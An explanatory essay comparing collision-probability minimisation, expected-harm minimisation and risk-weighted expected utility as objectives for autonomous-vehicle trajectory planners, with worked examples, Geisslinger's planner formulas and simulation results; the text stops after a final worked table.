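# Risk-Weighted Expected Utility or Expected Harm: Choosing the Objective for an Autonomous Vehicle That Trades Accident Probability Against Severity

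## The planner's decision and the rules that could make it

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Its trajectory planner is the software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. A trajectory specifies the car's position and heading at each moment of that period. The planner scores every trajectory it considers and chooses the one with the best score. Engineers call the scoring formula the objective function, and anything it leaves out does not affect where the car goes.

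Each possible accident has a probability and a severity, which is a number for how bad it is, such as the number of deaths or the chance of a serious injury. The planner may have to choose between a manoeuvre with a higher chance of a mild accident and one with a lower chance of a grave accident. Collision-probability minimisation picks the manoeuvre with the lowest chance of any accident, whatever its severity. Expected-harm minimisation multiplies the probability of each possible accident by its severity, adds up the products, and picks the manoeuvre with the smallest sum. Unlike both of these, a risk-averse rule gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The main candidate for such a rule is risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed as a theory of rational choice.

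### From many paths to one manoeuvre

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source planner that works in four steps. First, the software generates a set of trajectories from the car's current state. Second, a neural network predicts a most likely path for each nearby road user, with a spread of less likely positions around it. The software computes the probability of a collision from that spread and the car's own planned positions, and estimates the harm from the speeds, masses and angle of impact. Third, it sorts the trajectories by validity, and a trajectory that exceeds a preset maximum risk stays available only if nothing better exists. Fourth, it scores each trajectory in the best available class, normally by adding terms for risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the car reaches its destination).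 The car follows the trajectory with the lowest score for one time step, and then the procedure starts again.

The car therefore plans further ahead than it commits to driving. In *CLOVER* (2026), a more recent planner, each trajectory covers four seconds, with a position every half second. A pedestrian may step back from the kerb within the first second, and the next round of planning will start from a new prediction.

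Many newer planners are single neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a trajectory, but the scoring has survived the change. The strongest of these networks still generate candidates, score each one and return the highest, according to Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) puts the recipe in one line:

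$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} s(\tau, o)$$

Here o is the sensor observation, s is the score, and τ* is the trajectory the car drives. In these systems the score usually comes from another network, the scorer, which learns to imitate a standard of good driving that covers safety, progress and comfort. Xu and colleagues let the software search for new trajectories with higher scores instead of choosing from a fixed set, which improved the benchmark results of all seven planners they tested. Such a search makes it more important what the score rewards, because the car's driving ends up matching it more closely.

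Cars already in service follow a similar pattern. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that predicts the behaviour of other road users, generates trajectories, and learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and serves as a backstop against collisions. Neither account gives the penalty for a grave collision relative to a mild one. That relative penalty is the number that matters for choosing between the rules, and it exists in some form even where no engineer has written a formula for harm.

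### Small risks in ordinary driving

Much of the public debate about self-driving cars starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, objected that real cars act on estimates rather than choosing between two options with certain outcomes. A car may estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, and a 70% chance that she runs into the road. Goodall argued that the ethical questions in driving lie in more routine decisions, such as where to sit in the lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian and how long a gap to keep to the vehicle in front, each of which carries some risk of a crash. Once these decisions are built into software, even a small imbalance of risk affects who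 gets hurt over enough driving.

Much of this trade-off arises because the road has limited width. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) gives the example of a bicycle lane with no physical barrier between it and the cars. Keeping further from the bicycle lane makes a car less likely to hit a cyclist but more likely to hit oncoming traffic. Goodall discusses a related case from a patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise net safety, the middle car should edge towards the small car, presumably because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would then have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without being consulted.

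Two groups have measured such shifts in simulation. Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 scenarios and compared it with a version that counted only the risk to the car itself. Their planner moved risk onto the car from pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 scenarios and compared a planner that minimised the car's own risk with one that balanced it against everyone else's. The balancing planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The simulated road users in both studies did not react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets, but the studies do show that changing only the planner's objective changes who bears the risk.

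The planner must also weigh travel time against risk. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), survey participants ranked three options for a car behind a cyclist: wait, squeeze past within the lane, or overtake using the opposite lane. Waiting makes the passenger late for work, squeezing past frightens the cyclist, and overtaking in the opposite lane breaks a road rule. A planner that refused all risk would not avoid these trade-offs, because it would hardly move. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem.

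Ordinary driving requires balancing the probability of an accident against its severity, whereas in an unavoidable crash the probability is one and only the severity is left to discuss. Thoma, a philosopher who works on decisions under risk, suggests that it may be more important to get this balance right in ordinary driving, and perhaps to reason from there to the extreme cases.

### A lane change and a narrow road

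Thoma gives a numerical example of such a choice in a longer paper, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car carrying two people is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person trips into its path and dies. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way, and Thoma stipulates that the two manoeuvres do not differ in any other morally important way.

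Changing lanes has a lower chance of an accident and fewer expected deaths (0.002 against 0.003), so minimising collision probability and minimising expected harm both favour it. Thoma nevertheless expects that many people, even with time to reflect, would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and she finds that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

Thoma's expectation is a philosopher's judgement about a case she calls stylised, and she offers no survey to support it. Staying in lane is also what happens if nobody intervenes, so someone might stay because they dislike causing a death by swerving, even if they have no special dread of a double death. Thoma stipulates this difference away, but it probably still affects some people's intuitions. One could test for it by swapping the numbers, so that staying carries the 0.1% chance of two deaths and changing lanes the 0.3% chance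 of one. Someone who stayed out of risk aversion should now change lanes.

The two simpler rules agree about the lane change, so we need another case to separate them. Krügel describes one from a survey. A self-driving car with no passengers approaches a point where the road narrows, with five road workers on one side and one on the other, and it must put one side at risk. In one version, the chance of an accident is 1.0% on the single worker's side and 0.8% on the side with five. Suppose that an accident kills everyone on the side where it happens.

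| Case | Manoeuvre | Chance of an accident | Deaths in that accident | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | Stay in lane | 0.3% | 1 | 0.003 |
| Lane change | Change lanes | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |
| Narrow road | Endanger the single worker | 1.0% | 1 | 0.010 |
| Narrow road | Endanger the five workers | 0.8% | 5 | 0.040 |

Minimising collision probability sends the car towards the five people. This lowers the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points but quadruples the expected deaths.

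Something close to this rule is common in engineering, though the rule looks hard to defend when stated that way. Krügel finds that engineers writing about self-driving cars treat avoiding collisions as the highest priority and often call other vehicles simply "obstacles". *FlowR2A* (2026) describes a similar approach in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark whose driving score falls to zero after any at-fault collision with another road user, so a scrape and a fatal crash receive the same score.

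One reason to leave severity out of the rule is that it is hard to forecast. Goodall notes that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk passenger twice as likely as a sober one, but a car's sensors can rarely determine the age or sobriety of people in another vehicle. Leaving severity out also spares the designer from deciding how much each person's injuries should count. And in most traffic, the trajectory least likely to end in a collision will be fairly harmless anyway.

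Minimising the probability of a collision can lead to a bad choice when some accident is likely whatever the car does. Goodall imagines a car programmed to give first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. If it were about to hit another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing it, even though braking would have led to a slow and much less severe crash. Accelerating reduces the chance of a collision from 100% to 99%, and the rule ignores severity.

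Expected harm also has a precedent in industry. Goodall discusses a Google patent that describes a car stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. For each bad event that might result from moving to the left lane, the patent's method multiplies a magnitude by a probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so the penalty is 1. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. The magnitudes are only examples, but the method calculates expected harm and puts lost information on the same scale as hitting a pedestrian.

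### Three meanings of "risk aversion"

Someone who stays in lane in Thoma's case is risk-averse in the everyday sense. But engineers and philosophers use "risk-averse" to mean three different things, and a designer would build each into a different part of the objective.

The designer can let the severity scale rise faster than the number of victims. If two deaths in one accident count as four times as bad as one death, staying in lane scores 0.003 and changing lanes 0.004, so staying has the lower expected harm. The designer still minimizes expected harm and has changed only how bad a double death is taken to be. Economists explain caution about money in the same way. In Thoma's example, a person prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. The preference makes sense if the first £100 is worth more to that person than the next £200. Applying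 this approach to deaths is more awkward, because the second death in an accident then counts three times as much as the first. Thoma instead assumes that all lives are equally valuable, so severity in her case is the number of people killed.

Giving extra weight to the probability of bad outcomes does not change the severity scale. Two deaths remain exactly twice as bad as one, but the calculation treats a 0.1% chance as if it were, say, 0.4%, and a 0.3% chance as if it were 0.7%. Staying now scores 0.007 and changing lanes 0.008, because the probability of the worse accident, which was the smaller of the two, has grown by the larger factor. Thoma uses the term "pure" risk aversion for the caution that remains after every outcome has received its true value, and REU represents it with a function that turns probabilities into weights. The same decision to stay in lane can thus result from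 two different calculations, and we cannot tell from the decision alone which of them a person accepts.

Putting a high price on harm relative to delay is also called risk aversion, and it is probably what most passengers would notice. Goodall quotes figures from the US Department of Transportation of $9.4 million to prevent a death and $13.30 for each hour of travel time saved per person. At those prices, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is worth delaying one passenger by about 42 minutes. A designer who doubled the price of a death would get a slower car that waited longer behind cyclists, but the car would still only be minimising expected cost. In Thoma's lane change, the new price would not affect the decision. Both manoeuvres involve the same delay, and the price multiplies 0.003 and 0.002 alike, so changing lanes remains the better choice however high the price.

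### Which rule, and what public opinion can settle

The designer has to decide whether the objective should be to minimise collision probability, to minimise expected harm (on whatever severity scale is used), or to follow a rule such as risk-weighted expected utility (REU) that adds pure risk aversion.

Krügel and Uhl's *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (2022) found that most people would rather balance accident probability against severity than minimise probability alone, and their *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) found the same in eight countries. These findings do not show that people support risk aversion, because expected harm also balances the two by multiplying probability by severity.

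In the narrow-road case, a person who sends the car towards the single worker rejects collision-probability minimisation, but the choice doesn't show whether they prefer expected harm or a risk-averse rule. Both rules recommend it, because the manoeuvre that endangers the five has both the higher expected number of deaths and the worse possible outcome. Learning whether people want risk aversion in their cars requires choices where the two rules disagree, as they do in the lane change. Whether the public's departure from collision-probability minimisation settles anything beyond the rejection of that rule depends on whether the surveys include such choices and what people chose in them.

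## Computing the expected harm of a trajectory

To minimise expected harm, a planner needs a probability and a severity for every collision a trajectory might lead to, and it must recompute them about ten times a second. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues is a useful example because its formulas, code and test results are all public. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains the method in more detail and tests its parts separately.

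The planner's cost function includes expected harm and other terms, one of which depends only on the worst possible injury. These terms need to be considered separately because only some of them are relevant to the choice between expected harm and risk aversion.

### Sampling and sorting the trajectories

The software starts from a reference path, a line of waypoints along the road to the destination. It describes the car's position by its distance along this path and its distance to the side of it. It then picks several sideways positions and several speeds for the car to reach two seconds from now, and joins the car's present state to each of them with a smooth curve. Every combination of a sideways curve and a speed curve is a candidate trajectory. Geisslinger found that horizons longer than two seconds took more computing time without significantly improving the results. With a one-second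 horizon, the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking before it began to overtake.

Each candidate trajectory falls into one of four validity levels. From lowest to highest, these are trajectories that the car physically cannot drive, trajectories that lead to a collision as planned, trajectories that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid trajectories. If no valid trajectory is left, the software ignores comfort and mobility and compares the best remaining candidates on risk alone.

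### From predicted positions to collision probabilities

The neural network that predicts the movements of nearby road users works from up to two seconds of each one's past positions, the past positions of others close by, and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network gives an expected position and a normal distribution around it in two dimensions. The distribution is like a hill of probability, wide where the prediction is uncertain and narrow where it is confident. The chance of a collision at time t is roughly the part of the hill that lies under the car's planned footprint:

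$$p(t) \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f_t(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here f is the probability density of the other road user's position, and the limits of the integrals are the edges of the self-driving car. To account for the other vehicle's length, the software uses three distributions, one each for its centre, front and rear.

Geisslinger points out that the normal distribution in this method spreads in all directions, including across walls and verges where no vehicle can drive. The probability that remains on the road then adds up to less than one, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. The planner also accounts only for uncertainty about where others will go, not about where they are now. Any such error carries over into the expected harm.

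### From a collision to a chance of serious injury

The harm model begins with the sudden change of velocity that a crash causes, because injuries get worse as this change grows. For a road user A in a collision with B, the change is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2}$$

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between the two directions of travel. The second formula gives the speed of one road user relative to the other. The fraction in the first formula shares this speed out according to mass, and the lighter party gets the larger share. A cyclist whom a car hits therefore undergoes nearly all of the change, and the people in the car hardly any.

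A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1, then turns the velocity change into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

H is the probability of an injury of grade MAIS3+. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal), and a person's MAIS is the grade of their worst injury. MAIS3+ means the worst injury is grade 3 (serious) or higher. Geisslinger fitted the coefficients c to American crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and a steeper one for pedestrians and cyclists. One coefficient depends on where the vehicle is struck. In the records, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side only because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so Geisslinger gave both sides the same coefficient.

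Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age, gender and property damage out of the model. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life, so a broken thigh and a death both count as "serious". A faster crash still gets a higher harm score because it makes a serious injury more likely, but the score cannot exceed 1.

The model also gives each road user a single harm value, since the sensors cannot detect how many people another vehicle carries. A car with five people counts the same as a car with one. In Thoma's lane-change case, where staying in lane endangers one person and changing lanes endangers two people in another car, this planner would count the two people as one. A designer who wanted it to avoid accidents with several deaths would first have to give it an estimate of how many people are at risk.

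### A cyclist and an oncoming car

Suppose a 1,500 kg self-driving car, travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h), is about to pass a cyclist riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. Another 1,500 kg car is coming the other way, also at 12 metres per second. Let c₀ be 4 for the cyclist and 6 for people in cars, let c₁ be 0.3, and let the area coefficient be zero. These coefficients are illustrative, not Geisslinger's fitted values.

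If the car hits the cyclist, the relative speed is 7 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by 1,500/1,590 × 7 = 6.6 metres per second, which gives a harm of 1/(1 + e^(4 − 1.98)), or about 0.117. The harm to the car's passenger is about 0.003. In a head-on crash with the other car, the relative speed is 24 metres per second, each car's velocity changes by 12 metres per second, and the harm on each side is about 0.083.

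The self-driving car can pass close to the cyclist or swing wide. Suppose the two trajectories have the collision probabilities below and the car cannot hit both road users. Each risk is the probability of a collision times its harm, in serious injuries per million passes.

| | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of hitting the oncoming car | 0.1% | 0.4% |
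| Chance of any collision | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Risk to the cyclist | 585 | 117 |
| Risk to own passenger from hitting the cyclist | 15 | 3 |
| Risk to own passenger from the head-on crash | 83 | 332 |
| Risk to the oncoming car | 83 | 332 |
| Total expected harm | 766 | 784 |

Minimising collision probability favours the wide pass, but minimising expected harm favours the close one, because a head-on crash can injure people in both cars. The margin is so small that the wide pass would have the lower expected harm if the cyclist were riding at 4.8 metres per second instead of 5. Choosing the wrong trajectory in such a near tie adds little to total expected harm, but it matters a great deal to the cyclist, whose risk is five times higher in the close pass.

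### Turning two seconds of risk into one number

The example assumed one collision probability per road user for the whole trajectory, whereas the planner calculates one for every tenth of a second. For each road user i and trajectory u, it keeps only the largest product of probability and harm:

$$R_i(u) = \max_t \; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

Adding up the products instead would count the same accident repeatedly. If the car is beside the cyclist for five time steps, with a 0.5% chance of a collision at each, the sum is 2.5%. But a cyclist who has swerved into the car's path at the first step will probably still be there at the second, so the five chances largely describe one accident. The true chance of a collision lies somewhere between 0.5% and 2.5%. The software cannot calculate it more precisely because the network predicts each moment separately, without showing how the moments are connected.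 Geisslinger accepts the maximum as an approximation for this reason.

The maximum leaves out how long the danger lasts. A car that stays beside the cyclist for the full two seconds has the same risk as one that passes in half a second, if their worst moments are equally bad. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner instead adds up the risk over all time steps, with a discount for later ones, so it penalises a car for lingering next to someone. This sum is also only an approximation to expected harm, because it counts some accidents several times and would grow if the engineers divided the same two seconds into shorter steps. Geisslinger also considered discounting later risks, but rejected the idea because it would add another parameter to set and make the risk term harder to assess separately.

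### Five principles in one planner

In the weighted sum that scores a valid trajectory, mobility costs rise when the car falls behind its target speed, for example, and comfort costs rise with hard braking or sharp steering. The risk cost is itself a combination of four principles:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

The letters B, E, M and R stand for Bayes, equality, maximin and responsibility, each w is a weight, and n is the number of separate risks in the scene. The preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues has a misprint in the last term, where it repeats the Bayes cost. If the misprinted formula were taken literally, the two Bayes terms would cancel and expected harm would disappear from the planner. The formula above comes from Geisslinger's thesis and fits the preprint's explanation of the last term.

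The Bayes cost is the average of all the risks:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$$

Since n is the same for every trajectory in a scene, the trajectory with the lowest average also has the lowest total. This term is expected harm, apart from the approximation over time. The cyclist example has four risks, and the Bayes cost is 191.5 for the close pass and 196 for the wide one.

The responsibility cost adds up the same risks after multiplying each by a number r between 0 and 1, which is higher for someone who is more to blame for the danger. Subtracting it from the Bayes cost leaves

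$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)R_i$$

This is still expected harm, except that some people's risk counts for less. If a pedestrian crosses on a red light and r is 0.3, the planner gives her risk 70% of its normal weight. Because r is always below 1, increasing her risk never lowers the weighted harm. To decide who is responsible, the software checks whether the collision would happen somewhere the other road user could legally have reached. Motor vehicles also receive a small r for their mass, regardless of how their drivers behave. Geisslinger leaves the exact values for different offences to later research.

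Equality concerns how risk is distributed between people. Its cost is the average difference between the risks, taken over all pairs:

$$J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$$

The average difference is 285 for the close pass, where the cyclist bears most of the danger, and 200 for the wide pass. Geisslinger later used weights of 0.53 for the Bayes cost and 0.12 for the equality cost, and with these the equality term is enough to make the wide pass the better choice. The equality term does not distinguish a likely scrape from an unlikely disaster with the same expected harm, although a designer who saw only the resulting manoeuvre might take it for caution about grave accidents. Used alone, the term can also produce absurd rankings. In one of Geisslinger's examples, it ranks an option in which two people are certain to suffer the greatest possible harm above one in which a single person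 has a 10% chance of a slight injury, because the first option gives both people the same expected harm.

Maximin is the one term that leaves probability out:

$$J_M = \left[\max_i H_i\right]^{\gamma}$$

The maximin term takes the greatest harm that any road user could suffer. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, makes this value smaller so that it doesn't swamp the other terms, which contain very low probabilities. Geisslinger included maximin so that the planner could treat a likely mild accident differently from an unlikely grave one, even when the product of probability and harm is the same for both. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off.

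Geisslinger illustrates the drawback with a choice between two options. In the first, two people are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5. In the second, each has a 50% chance of a harm of 1. The second has the lower expected harm (1.0 against 1.1), but maximin chooses the first. It would still do so if the chances in the second fell to one in a million.

Maximin does not distinguish between the two ways of passing the cyclist either. Both collisions are possible on both trajectories, so the worst harm is 0.117 in each case, and the car could reduce it only by slowing down. This is consistent with Geisslinger's simulations, in which the maximin cost had the closest correlation of all the risk terms with the cost of departing from the target speed.

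The planner already includes a crude kind of risk aversion, because choosing by the worst case is equivalent to maximizing risk-weighted expected utility with the most risk-averse risk function possible.

The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, is a limit applied when the planner sorts trajectories, not a term in the risk cost. Geisslinger demonstrates it with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the planner overtakes because the gain in speed outweighs the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter. The limit applies to the product of probability and harm, so it makes the car more cautious without giving grave accidents extra weight.

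### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some come from recorded traffic, and others are deliberately dangerous. They are hard to solve, and even the winning entries in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved 36% of the scenarios in the first phase and 50% in the second. The crash rates are therefore much higher than on real roads, and only the comparison between planners is informative.

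Three versions each used a single principle. A "mixed" version combined Bayes, equality and maximin, with weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 from an online survey of 247 people. A "selfish" version minimised only the risk to the self-driving car, and a baseline version had no risk term at all. Responsibility played no part, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths. Geisslinger used the harm model to score each crash that occurred and added up the scores.

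| Planner | Harm to the self-driving car | Harm to all others | Of which pedestrians and cyclists | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes (expected harm) | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixed | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

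The expected-harm planner caused the least total harm, about half as much as the baseline. Although it was designed to do this, the result was not guaranteed, because it relied on rough probabilities and the maximum over time. Compared with the selfish planner, it reduced total harm by only 4% but harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half. In these scenarios, the main reason to count everyone's risk is therefore its effect on who gets hurt.

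Maximin did almost as badly as a planner with no risk term, and it caused three times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the expected-harm planner. Maximin compares trajectories only by their worst possible injury, so it doesn't favor those where a crash is less likely. This result is evidence against using worst-case harm alone, but we can infer little from it about milder forms of risk aversion, which still account for how likely each accident is.

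The mixed planner did about as well as the expected-harm planner, even though maximin had a weight of 0.35. It caused slightly less harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but a single crash could account for the difference of 0.08. Bayes, equality and maximin usually favoured similar trajectories, but in some scenarios those trajectories were more than ten metres apart after two seconds. Any moral disagreement between the principles would be concentrated in those scenarios.

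The fixed behaviour of the simulated traffic also affects the harm figures. A driver behind a slow car would normally brake, but a simulated one may run into it, which penalises cautious planners. The self-driving car, unlike other road users, can also hit walls and the edge of the road, so its share of the harm is too high.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk to the mixed planner affected total harm more than switching between the mixed planner and pure expected harm. Total harm fell from 15.21 with no limit to 14.13 with a limit of one in a thousand, 13.32 at one in ten thousand and 12.00 at one in a hundred thousand, then rose to 12.73 at one in a million. Once every available trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner stops trading risk against speed, which appears to have prevented some crashes. Geisslinger attributes the rise at the strictest limit to the simulated traffic, in which driving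 slowly or stopping can cause accidents.

Other researchers can check these comparisons using TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* code repository, which includes ready-made settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners. Running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor.

### Newer ways of calculating harm

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk directly as the expected severity of a collision:

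$$R = \int_{\text{collisions}} s(\theta, v_e, v_o)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The integral runs over every combination of positions, headings and speeds, written z, in which the two vehicles touch. The severity s depends on the angle θ between the vehicles and on their speeds. If s is a constant, the formula reduces to the probability of a collision multiplied by that constant. Minimising expected harm is therefore the same as minimising collision probability when every collision is equally bad.

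To calculate the integral quickly enough for a moving car, Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles. Each pair of circles can have its own severity formula, so a side impact can count for more than a rear impact. Because the circles extend slightly beyond the vehicle, the method tends to overestimate the collision probability, whereas Geisslinger's normal distributions tend to underestimate it.

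Their worked example measures severity by kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed and has no upper limit, while Geisslinger's injury curve levels off at 1. Two planners that both minimise expected harm could therefore choose differently when a trajectory carries a small chance of a very fast crash, solely because their severity scales differ.

In their study of collective risk, Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger's planner for calculating risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. They argue that a collision may be worse for one party than for the other, and that each may be more or less certain about what the other will do. The point about unequal harm seems too strong as a criticism, because Geisslinger's formula does assign different harms to a cyclist and a car passenger in the same crash. The point about uncertainty is fair, because the planner has no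 term for how predictable the car is to others. In one of the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a car merging into a line of traffic accelerates into a narrow gap when the other drivers can predict its movements well, but slows down and takes a larger gap further back when they cannot.

Expected harm can also guide a planner during training. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving agent by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in response to rewards. The agent earns rewards for driving well, and each action also has a cost that combines collision probability with harm, following Geisslinger's formulation. Training looks for the policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) with the highest expected reward J whose expected total cost D stays below a limit η:

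$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

The training algorithm enforces the limit by penalizing the agent for harm and raising the penalty whenever expected harm exceeds the limit. In tests on recorded traffic, the agent had lower risk than the methods Li and Okhrin compared it with, and it still drove well. However, the limit applies to an average, so an agent could meet it by taking many small risks or a few large ones, and the formula treats the two alike if their expected harm is the same.

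Training also replays dangerous moments more often than they occur in the data. The stated purpose is to help the agent learn from events it would otherwise rarely encounter, although this might look like risk weighting.

### What is known about industry practice

Manufacturers have published much less. The Google patent about the car stuck behind a truck belongs to a series that Waymo later continued. These patents describe scoring each possible action by multiplying the magnitude of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. They do not settle how the magnitudes should be chosen or who should choose them. They also do not show what the companies' cars do, since a company may never use a method it patents and may use others that it keeps secret.

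Safety standards do not settle the formula either. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers classify each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. These classes determine how strict the safety measures have to be. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024) notes that the standard never states how much risk is acceptable. A 2022 European Union regulation leaves it to the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define that level. Because the standard calls risk a "combination" of probability and severity without requiring that the two be multiplied, a manufacturer could satisfy it with expected harm or with a rule that gives grave accidents extra weight.

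## How risk-weighted expected utility ranks and weighs outcomes

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) uses the same probabilities and severities as expected harm, but the weight of an accident also depends on how it ranks among the manoeuvre's possible outcomes.

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017), a summary of Buchak's book on risk-weighted expected utility, introduces the theory with a choice between two jobs. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the person choosing. A dull, stable job has a utility of 4 for certain. A start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives the start-up an expected utility of 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's 4.

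Buchak reaches the same number by starting from the worst outcome and working up. At the start-up, the person is sure of at least 1. There is an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of the last 1:

$$1 + 0.8\times 3 + 0.3\times 2 + 0.01\times 1 = 4.01$$

REU applies a risk function r to each probability in this sum. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10. The stable job is still worth 4, because its outcome is certain and r(1) = 1, so it ranks higher.

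For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, the general formula is

$$\text{REU} = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\bigl[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\bigr]$$

Here u is utility and Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, like p², then r(p) is less than p between 0 and 1, so a benefit gets less weight than its probability and the person is risk-averse. If r is concave, the person is risk-seeking. With r(p) = √p, for example, the value of the start-up rises to 4.88.

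### The formula for accidents

A planner works with harm, so it needs the formula the other way round. Suppose a manoeuvre can end without an accident, in an accident of severity s₁, or in a worse one of severity s₂. The utility of each outcome is minus its severity. Starting from the worst outcome gives

$$\text{REU} = -s_2 + r(1-P_{\text{worse}})\,(s_2-s_1) + r(1-P_{\text{any}})\,s_1$$

where P_any is the probability of any accident and P_worse is the probability of the worse one. Reversing the sign and writing w(p) for 1 − r(1 − p) turns this into a risk-weighted harm:

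$$H_w = w(P_{\text{any}})\,s_1 + w(P_{\text{worse}})\,(s_2-s_1)$$

Any accident has a severity of at least s₁, so the planner multiplies s₁ by the weight for an accident of either kind. Only the worse accident adds s₂ − s₁, so the planner multiplies that difference by the weight for the worse accident alone. Each additional level of severity adds one term to the sum. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the smallest total.

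Suppose a self-driving car is sliding down an icy hill towards a junction. It can steer for a gap in the crossing traffic or slow itself by scraping along the crash barrier. A light injury has a severity of 1 and a grave injury a severity of 10.

| | Steer for the gap | Scrape the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 70% | 10% |
| Light injury | 20% | 86% |
| Grave injury | 10% | 4% |
| Expected harm | 1.20 | 1.26 |
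| Risk-weighted harm, r(p) = p² | 2.22 | 1.70 |

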